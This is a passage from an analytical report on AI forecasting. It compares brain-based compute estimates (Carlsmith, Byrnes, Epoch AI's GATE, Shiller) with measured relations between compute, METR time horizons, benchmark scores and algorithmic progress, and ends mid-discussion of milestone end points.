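The brain is stronger proof that running an intelligence is possible than that training one is. A working brain shows that a physical system can do everything a person does with a brain's resources. Carlsmith estimates only how much compute would be enough in principle to match the brain. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his estimates leave out the training or engineering that could create such a system. A growing child shows that learning can also take few resources, but only for a learner that starts with a human genome.

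### If current methods stall

METR's time horizons and the other capability trends mostly measure language models and the reinforcement learning that companies have added to them. If progress from these methods levels off, the past trends will be of little use for predicting how fast their replacements improve. Forecasters could still use an estimate of the brain's computation, because it doesn't depend on the method. The estimate's value as a backup therefore grows with the chance that current methods stall.

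*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, gives the fullest version of this position. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered, and he offers the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that it exists. He regards the cortex as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, which has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

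According to *Foom & Doom 1*, a new paradigm based on this core would need "frighteningly little training compute" by the standards of language models. Byrnes also expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between the two stages. If so, forecasters would get a useful trend for the new paradigm only when it was almost too late to use it.

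In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates how much compute such a system would need to run. He assumes that its makers know how to build it and have spent a few years making it more efficient. He thinks there is a 75 percent chance that a gaming computer from January 2023, with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. By human level, he means able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

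The estimate starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method. Carlsmith allowed up to $10^{15}$ spikes through synapses per second and up to 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes cuts the first figure to at most $10^{14}$ and the second to 1, so his total is

$$10^{14} \times 1 = 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The graphics card performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. For memory, Byrnes argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, which is 12.5 gigabytes.

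He thinks the real requirement could be about a hundred times lower, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly instead of imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in one step, but it would take vastly longer to do so by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. His other example is a 1990 games console. Imitating it perfectly required a computer about a thousand times as fast as the console, while rougher imitations ran well on computers about eight times as fast. These examples show only that such a factor exists, and he doesn't justify setting it at 100.

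Byrnes rejects two common views of how efficient AI will be compared with the brain. Some people expect AI to become far more efficient, because evolution barely selected for programming or invention. Christiano remarked in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, and that nobody knows how much better use science makes of the brain than chess does. Others expect AI to remain far less efficient for a long time, because the brain contains much finely tuned machinery. Byrnes thinks a small team could find what matters in that machinery by trial and error. The 108 forecasters who answered a related question on the prediction site Metaculus were closer to the second view. Their median forecast, for five years after the first human-level AI, was $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, at least three and a half orders of magnitude above his estimate. He notes that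 their definition of human level was much less demanding than his.

One reader accepted $10^{14}$ as a good estimate of the spikes but objected to the comparison with a graphics card. Only a small share of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, whereas a card reaches its rated speed only when it processes large, regular blocks of numbers. A card whose rated speed matches the brain's could therefore still run a brain-like algorithm far too slowly.

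The argument matters most for timelines when it is applied to training, but Byrnes says the least about training in his 2023 estimate. He points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, and admits he has no great explanation. A lifetime of $10^9$ seconds at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s comes to $10^{23}$ FLOP. With the language models' ratio, training the same system would take $10^{30}$ FLOP.

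By 2025 he guessed that a single gaming card could even train the system from scratch. At $10^{23}$ FLOP, an RTX 4090 would need about 38 years, because it would be processing a human lifetime of experience at roughly human speed. With the hundredfold discount, it would need about four and a half months. His claim about training is therefore practical only if that discount, which he doesn't justify, is roughly right, or if the system can learn from much less experience than a person gets.

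An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes grants that profitable technologies seldom appear long after they become possible, but he cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. One critic pointed to several newer network designs that match the transformer, the standard design for language models, without clearly beating it. The critic took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another participant replied that these designs might have the same limits because they share an approach.

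A researcher who had modelled deeper parts of the brain made what may be the most useful objection for forecasters. This researcher had a hazy view that the cortex does roughly what transformers do, building a large predictive model of the world, and that language models mainly lack the structures beneath it. If that is right, the successor would be a language model with additions, existing trends would still be informative about much of the system, and there would be less need for the insurance.

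The brain anchor also doesn't give a date for human-level AI. Another participant estimated that $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's computation, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If that much computation is enough, compute stopped being the obstacle some time ago. The remaining obstacle is $K(t)$, the knowledge of how to build such a system. Yudkowsky said nobody can graph $K(t)$, and knowing how much computation the brain uses doesn't help estimate it.

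The same participant argued that cheap experiments at this scale make discovery more likely, and put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20 percent if current progress fizzles. A sceptic asked why the requirement should be near one lifetime instead of closer to evolution's total, and the participant agreed to put some weight on both. The participant didn't derive the 20 percent from the anchors, but spreading probability evenly between those two gives 22 percent for ten years at Cotra's growth rate. As in Cotra's own model, that result depends more on the growth rate than on what is assumed about the brain.

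### Where the figure is still in use

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, still uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute to estimate how much compute is needed to run AI. The model assumes that AI can take over more tasks as developers get more compute for training and running their systems. In the model, replacing one worker with AI takes more compute for tasks that are harder to automate.

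Epoch AI bases the easy end on a real system, an early network that read printed characters using up to about a million FLOP per character. At 20 characters a second, that is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounds up to $10^{15}$. It bases the hard end on the brain because no existing system can do those tasks. Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s comes to about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP a year, and Epoch AI raises this to $10^{24}$ because the brain is highly efficient. It allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

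The table converts that range into H100 chips at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, and into the number of workers AI could have replaced on the hardest tasks at the start of 2025. It uses *GATE*'s estimate that $10^{28}$ FLOP a year were then available for running AI.

| Running compute per worker (FLOP a year) | H100 chips per worker | Workers at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0.3 | 1 million |
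| $10^{24}$ | 32 | 10,000 |
| $10^{26}$ | 3,200 | 100 |

Epoch AI and Byrnes both start from Carlsmith's report but adjust its estimate in opposite directions. Epoch AI's default in *GATE* is equivalent to $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, about 300 times Byrnes's $10^{14}$, and Byrnes thinks even $10^{14}$ is generous. Cotra applies a tenfold penalty, which puts her estimate between theirs. They disagree about how well engineers will do compared with evolution, and more neuroscience would settle only part of that disagreement.

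Measurements of the compute AI systems use could replace some of this. A language model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so one with $10^{11}$ parameters that produced 100 tokens a second without pause would use about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP a year. That is between the two ends of *GATE*'s scale. If researchers recorded how much compute AI systems use on tasks of increasing difficulty, they could check whether it rises as steeply as *GATE* assumes. Systems that reason at length or make many attempts at once would need more. But no system can yet do the tasks at the top of the scale, so researchers would have to extrapolate to them, and the brain would still be useful as a check.

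*GATE* uses biological estimates in two other places. The first is its training requirement for automating every task, $10^{36.5}$ FLOP, which comes from Cotra's report. A forecaster could instead use a requirement based on time horizons, as the AI Futures Model does. The second is the limit on how efficient algorithms can become. Cotra's lifetime figure is twelve orders of magnitude below one estimate of the training requirement, which suggests that algorithms could become far more efficient. But the default in Epoch AI's parameter table is only four orders, so a trend has already replaced the biological estimate here. The default matches Epoch AI's argument that algorithms improved by about four orders in the preceding decade and could plausibly do so again.

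In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead uses the figure to estimate how many AI systems may exist with traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. In one of his methods, he takes the world's AI computing capacity, assumes a small share of it runs digital minds, and divides that share by the compute each mind needs.

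For that last number, he considers both the brain and Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models, whose computing requirements anyone can calculate. He treats 100 tokens as one second of a mind's activity. The counts below assume his moderate forecast for 2030 and that digital minds use 0.01 percent of the world's computing capacity.

| Benchmark for one mind | FLOP/s | Digital minds in 2030 |
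|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | $10^{15}$ | 62,000 |
| The parts of the brain needed for thought | $10^{14}$ | 620,000 |
| Llama-3 405B | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 760,000 |
| Llama-2 7B | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 44 million |

Shiller lists the larger Llama model at $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, but his own formula gives a tenth of that, so the table uses the corrected figure. The model appears to agree closely with the whole brain only under his original figure.

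He prefers current models as a guide because he doesn't expect future AI to copy biology, and his headline results use the smallest model in the table. This choice affects one of his main conclusions, that compute is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. His separate estimate, based on demand, has a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050. In his moderate scenario, running them all continuously would take about 4 percent of the world's computing capacity if each needed as much compute as the brain, compared with 0.006 percent if each needed as much as Llama-2 7B. He considers 0.001 to 0.1 percent the most plausible share. Many of the systems would run for only a few hours a week, which reduces the compute needed, but compute could still be a real limit if each needed as much as the brain.

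Shiller's headline numbers already use the measured computing power needed to run language models in place of brain estimates, but this may not be what a mind needs. He doesn't think today's language models have minds to any strong degree, and a small model's computing power shows what a mind needs only if better training could give the same model the missing traits. He also chose the rate of 100 tokens per second. That is about 75 words, roughly thirty times as many as a person speaks in a second, and a slower rate would reduce the computing power per mind in proportion.

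## How closely AI skill follows compute

A forecaster can do without an estimate of the brain's compute only if compute predicts AI skill well enough to extrapolate. Compute might predict how one developer's models improve as they get larger but be little help in guessing which of two companies has the better model. It might also predict scores on knowledge tests better than it predicts the length of the programming jobs a model can finish. Forecasts like the AI Futures Model depend on how compute relates to job length, and there is less data on that than on how compute relates to test scores.

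### Larger models from the same family

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated that link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon $Y$ depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by a factor $A$ for better algorithms:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

They also assume that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that only a shortage of compute holds the experiments back. The growth rate of $A$ then settles at a fixed multiple $m$ of the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at the rate $g_C$, the horizon grows at

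$$g_Y = \gamma\,(1 + m)\,g_C$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each extra 1 percent of effective compute. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so $\gamma$ must have stayed constant, and a constant $\gamma$ means that the horizon is a power of effective compute. The premise of steady growth has weakened since, because METR (2026) found faster growth in the more recent years.

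To test the result, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained by the same method at different sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, with less care than METR usually takes, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points from far fewer than 30 models. They fitted one slope to all the data but gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels.

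The points flatten somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest models had too little data for their size. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error. The fit improved to 95 percent, and the slope from this corrected version is the one they use:

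$$Y \propto (AC)^{0.454}$$

Ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. A curve that flattens as compute rises fitted slightly better, at 97 percent. The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the researchers don't regard it as decisive.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect a power law. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps and the model fails each one independently with probability $\epsilon$. It then completes the task with probability $q = (1-\epsilon)^n$, so the longest task it can complete at success rate $q$ has about

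$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\epsilon}$$

steps. With a 1 percent chance of failure at each step, the 50 percent horizon is 69 steps, and halving the failure rate doubles it. If the failure rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

The mechanism is only roughly right. It implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 48 minutes for a system with a 50 percent horizon of two and a half hours, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 20 to 30 minutes. $\epsilon$ also can't be a model's error in predicting text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the removable error, which would lengthen the horizon 1.4 times instead of 2.8. Forecasters therefore can't derive the power of 0.454 from a scaling law for prediction error and have to rely on the measurement.

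### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues modeled what happens when developers can no longer increase their computing budgets as quickly. They took OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 from a press report and assumed that growth continues at its 2029–30 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

A one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033 on this projection, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them after more years of slow growth. They also grow if the relation between compute and horizon flattens. A one-week horizon is delayed by two years under the plain power law and by seven under the flattening curve.

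These delays depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows with compute growth. Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold, the study's own estimate. The horizon then doubles every 6.4 months. If compute growth slows to 2.2-fold a year, half the old rate in logarithmic terms, the model's doubling time rises to about 13 months. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, it would rise only to 9 months. When Whitfill and his co-authors added researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

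*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett (2025; not the Matthew Barnett of the Direct Approach), gives a reason to expect smaller delays. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each. Nine took negligible compute. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

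He counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea also helps large models. Among the improvements that needed appreciable compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. Assuming an outright dependence on experimental compute is probably too strong, but his data can't show how much weaker the assumption should be.

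### One benchmark and 809 models

Models from different companies differ in their algorithms as well as their compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of the two statistically. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text used to train it.

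They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{remainder}$$

where $y$ is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the company term captures what a developer does better than others at all times, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. Ten times the compute raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, or a score of 90 percent to 95 percent.

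Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and for 45 percent among the major developers. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was left unexplained by the equation. Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of their day. This is a different kind of percentage, though people who quote the results together tend to treat them as the same. The 32 and 45 percent figures are shares of the *differences* between models. The frontier figure is compute's share of the total when the equation's terms are added up for a single model, which was 77 percent for the best early model and 88 percent for the best late one. A model with an enormous training run will have a large share of this second kind even if compute is a poor guide to how it compares with its rivals.

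The difference between those two models' scores is more informative. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent, a rise of about 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale.

| Term | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole rise, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it used. The researchers relied on a website's estimate of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$. If the estimate were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and most of GPT-4.5's shortfall would disappear. Compute was still the main driver at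 the frontier when the researchers dropped every model whose figures came from that website.

The slope may also flatten here at higher levels of compute. In separate fits to the major developers' smaller and larger models, ten times the compute added 1.1 to the scale among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. Errors in the compute estimates for large closed models would also flatten the slope, so this result can't settle whether returns are falling.

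Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold. A forecaster who knows a model's compute and its maker can still be badly wrong about its score. But if the differences follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude in compute, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed alone covers four. Within the range of existing models, and for one kind of test, the measured relation between compute and score is clearly more precise than Carlsmith's estimate.

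Some of that spread may come from the way the researchers counted compute. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, and a count based on the small model's size and training text leaves out the teacher's compute. Over the period, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. At least some of these low-compute models probably gained part of their skill from teacher models that other developers had trained.

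### The best score a budget can buy

The variation between models matters less to a forecaster who wants to know what the *best* developers can do with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only 2 percent of models with the same pretraining compute exceed. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models, ran more than 2,000 themselves, and covered six benchmarks. On each, an S-shaped curve fitted this upper edge about as well as more flexible curves did:

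$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the curve gives scores of 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, 54 percent on hard mathematics problems, and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The compute figures cover only the base model's pretraining, while the scores come from models that developers had trained further. This *post-training* includes reinforcement learning and practice on example answers. Base models with more compute quite often scored lower than those with less, but the best score after post-training rose consistently with compute. On knowledge tests, base models were already close to the best post-trained scores at similar compute, but they were far below them in mathematics and in following instructions.

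Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring higher with the same compute. Over the whole span of their data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Both comparisons hold model size fixed instead of compute, so part of each rise may come from training on more text.

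The stability on four tests is good evidence that the relation holds over a few months. It is weaker evidence for extrapolation, because the researchers tested each curve only within the range of compute that the earlier and later models shared, and a forecaster has to extend the curve to training runs larger than any in the data. Also, a curve that ignored compute and predicted the same top score for every model had an average error on new models only about a quarter higher than the curves that used compute, on the measure the researchers used for fitting.

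Three common factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the six sets of scores, and only one of them rose clearly with pretraining compute. So a forecaster can't assume that larger pretraining runs will improve every skill together, even among the skills that developers already measure.

### How fast algorithms improve

All these relations shift as methods get better, so a forecast in effective compute requires an estimate of how quickly. The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared the prediction errors of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total gain of about 22,000-fold. People usually quote it as a threefold gain per year.

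*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in December 2025, uses skill instead of prediction error. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, they measured how much the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, a slope they call $k$. They treated whatever the best models gained beyond that slope as algorithmic progress. If the gain is $\Delta b$ a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

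$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

A small error in $k$ makes a large difference because $k$ is in the exponent. The less compute seems to help within a model family, the more progress is attributed to algorithms. The estimate is four- to fivefold progress a year using the first two Llama generations, and about twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their overall range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The power of 0.454 comes partly from the same Llama 3.1 models.

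*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly estimates a different quantity, the fall in compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the science questions, that compute fell about 3.2-fold a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. This figure comes from the prices of a few open models, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training.

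| What the researchers hold fixed | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on text, 2012–2023 | About 3x | Not compared here |
| Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Time horizon | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5x | Not compared here |
| Tadepalli's combination, mainly running compute | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The yearly figure in the MMLU-Pro row is converted from a result by Mertens and colleagues, who found that shared progress between their first and last periods, about 19 months apart, was worth 7.5 times the compute. The yearly figure is shaky because the estimated gain was already as large by the middle period as in the last, so their equation shows no shared progress after early 2024.

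The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest another reason for the disagreement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the improvements of the past decade. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold.

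The exception was the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolation puts the advantage at 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. Together, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data account for an estimated 88 percent of the gain that could be reconstructed up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude.

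If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention is a few inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow. Progress looks rapid when new models are compared with an LSTM, but may look small when they are compared with an early transformer. Progress would also slow if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new ideas using little compute. That gives some support to Whitfill's forecast of long delays, for a reason that Peter Barnett's catalogue of inventions that took little compute doesn't address. But the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the training runs of 2023 means extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

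The rate of efficiency progress also affects whether AI research could speed itself up. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers only if AI both learns new research tasks and gets cheaper to run fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns that this figure isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than any other number in the model. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

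### Checking the power against METR's trend

With the power of 0.454, a forecaster can calculate how fast the time horizon should have grown. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold, and the horizon should grow by a factor of

$$17.5^{0.454} \approx 3.7$$

a year. METR's full series has a doubling time of 196 days, which is growth of 3.6-fold a year.

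The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from METR's own trend. They divided the horizon's growth rate by the power, subtracted the growth rate of compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Putting the 3.5 back into the formula largely returns the growth rate they started with.

A fairer check uses estimates of algorithmic progress that don't depend on the horizon. Threefold progress, estimated from prediction errors, implies 3.4-fold growth in the horizon, and sixfold progress, estimated from combined benchmarks, implies 4.7-fold growth. Both are within the margin of error of METR's series, 3.1-fold to 4.8-fold. The power of 0.454 is therefore consistent with that series, but a fairly wide range of other values would be too.

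The recent data are harder to fit. In January 2026 METR published estimates from a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The last column of the table shows how fast algorithms would have needed to improve to produce each trend, if training compute grew fivefold a year and the power stayed at 0.454.

| Period | Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Algorithmic progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
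| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6x | 3.4x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 14x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 105x |

Algorithmic progress of 105-fold a year is thirty times the rate that fits the full series. Each year's gain would exceed the transformer's whole advantage over the LSTM at 2017 scale. Alternatively, the exponent relating the horizon to effective compute may have changed. To produce 17-fold growth in the horizon without faster algorithmic progress, the exponent would have to rise from 0.454 to about 1, so that doubling effective compute doubled the horizon.

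### What could fill the gap

The expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024 may be one reason AI skill doesn't closely follow total training compute. When reinforcement learning used only a small part of that compute, multiplying that part by ten hardly changed the total. A forecaster who plots skill against total compute therefore sees a large gain that the total doesn't explain and attributes it to algorithms.

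*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some support from outside METR's tasks. The researchers allowed for one change in how fast their capability score rose, and found it in April 2024, after which the score rose almost twice as fast. Their fitted formula for converting the score into a time horizon gives horizon growth of about 3.7-fold a year before the change and 13-fold after it. The first figure matches the growth expected from the power of 0.454, and the second is not far from METR's 17-fold.

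Progress also sped up across many other benchmarks, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all of the faster trend. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But the estimated change came some months before the first of these models, and the method used to estimate it isn't very reliable. It found an acceleration in 38 percent of tests on artificial data that had none.

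Running compute is another candidate, since reasoning models use far more of it on each task. None of the three studies includes it, though its effect may be large. In the earlier example from *Beyond Training*, extra running compute could replace 99 percent of the training compute. That is like having a hundred times the training compute, which at a power of 0.454 makes the horizon eight times as long. Since 2024, the horizon's yearly growth factor has been 4.7 times what the formula predicts, so one such gain could cover the difference for about 16 months. After that, developers would need another such gain, at a higher cost per task.

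Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while reasoning. When they included the ten models, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest factor. This is consistent with developers getting part of their recent gains from reinforcement learning and from compute spent running models, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Models learn to use long reasoning well through reinforcement learning, so the two inputs tend to increase together.

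An experiment could separate the effects of reasoning time and reinforcement learning. Researchers would run one trained model on METR's tasks with several limits on how long it may reason, then repeat this with versions that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning. The results would give a separate exponent for each input, as the Llama and Qwen models did for pretraining. Until then, forecasters who extend the trend since 2024 are extrapolating at least two inputs whose effects nobody has measured on these tasks.

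Part of the gap may also come from measurement error. The fit since 2024 covers about two years and relatively few models. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models because it lacks the capacity to test every release. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the newest models in the January data, the top of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate, and skilled people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. METR also says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It didn't retest models from before 2023 on the revised task set, so the 196-day figure combines old measurements with new ones.

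Errors of that size could explain some of the acceleration, but probably not all of it. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If the first model's true horizon was twice the measured value and the last model's was half the measured value, there were two fewer doublings. Growth then falls from 17-fold to between eight- and ninefold a year, which is still more than double what the power of 0.454 predicts. Tadepalli uses the trend since 2023. The 95 percent interval for that trend's doubling time is 107 to 161 days, just below the interval of 162 to 223 days for the full series.

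### From the power to a compute requirement

The power of 0.454 turns a target horizon into a compute requirement. To lengthen the horizon from 2.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, AI needs an 800-fold gain, which takes

$$800^{1/0.454} \approx 2.5 \times 10^6$$

times the effective compute. At 17.5-fold growth a year that is about five years from the end of 2025, roughly the same date as extending the seven-month doubling time.

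That match also follows from how the numbers are related. If the true power were lower, the compute requirement would be higher, but the same historical trend would imply faster algorithmic progress, so the date would hardly change. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing and algorithms to keep improving as they have doesn't need to know the power. The power matters if the growth of compute changes, or if the forecaster wants to compare the requirement with a brain anchor.

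If the system with the 2.5-hour horizon took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, the requirement is about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP with 2025 methods. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, the equivalent requirement would be about $10^{35}$ FLOP, between her medium-horizon anchor of $10^{33}$ and her long-horizon anchor of $10^{36}$. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, it would be about $10^{37}$ FLOP with a power of 0.35 instead of 0.454, and about $10^{34}$ with a power of 0.55.

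## Whether a measured trend shows where human-level ability lies

The target of one working year in that calculation was a choice. A trend shows how fast the time horizon grows, but to get a date, a forecaster must also decide what horizon counts as reaching the milestone. Forecasters have never seen an Automated Coder, so they can't measure its horizon.

In the AI Futures Model, each forecaster supplies this number by judgment. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes

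$$\log_2 \frac{3}{1} \approx 1.6$$

doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling.

His median date moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so other changes mattered too. The largest was probably his cut in the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table shows both effects on a plain exponential. It starts from an 80 percent horizon of four hours, the value Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

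| Horizon required | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 58 months | 42 months |
| One working year | 49 months | 36 months |

A threefold change in the end point is small, though, compared with Kokotajlo's earlier range of a month to a hundred years, which covers more than ten doublings.

### Why there is no human horizon to aim at

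AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people don't seem to have a time horizon that AI could catch up with. Teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, and nobody thinks writing a long book takes more intelligence than writing a short one. A programmer who can do a week's work can usually carry on for a year, presumably because people notice and correct their mistakes along the way.

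The end point is therefore the task length at which an AI that still has a limit could replace programmers who don't have one. That length depends on how well a company can split a large project into pieces the AI can handle, which METR's tests don't measure. It also depends on the shape of the curve. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says that if he switched from a faster-than-exponential curve to a plain exponential, he would also interpret horizon lengths differently, which leaves the requirement "kinda up in the air". So a forecaster has to choose the curve and the end point together.

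METR (2026) notes that doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a research speedup, METR would need to record how people spend their time when they work with AI, including time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking.

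One critic of the AI Futures Model tried to infer the end point from the work AI already does. Suppose AI could do a share $s$ of AI research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, while the horizon grew eightfold. If the share follows an S-shaped curve, its log-odds, $\ell(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, rise by the same amount with every further eightfold increase. To reach 95 percent, the horizon must then grow by a factor of

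$$8^{\,\frac{\ell(0.95)-\ell(0.375)}{\ell(0.375)-\ell(s)}}$$

The critic assumed that AI could have done at most 20 percent at the start of 2025, and calculated a requirement of 14 years. The other two rows show the formula's results for different starting shares.

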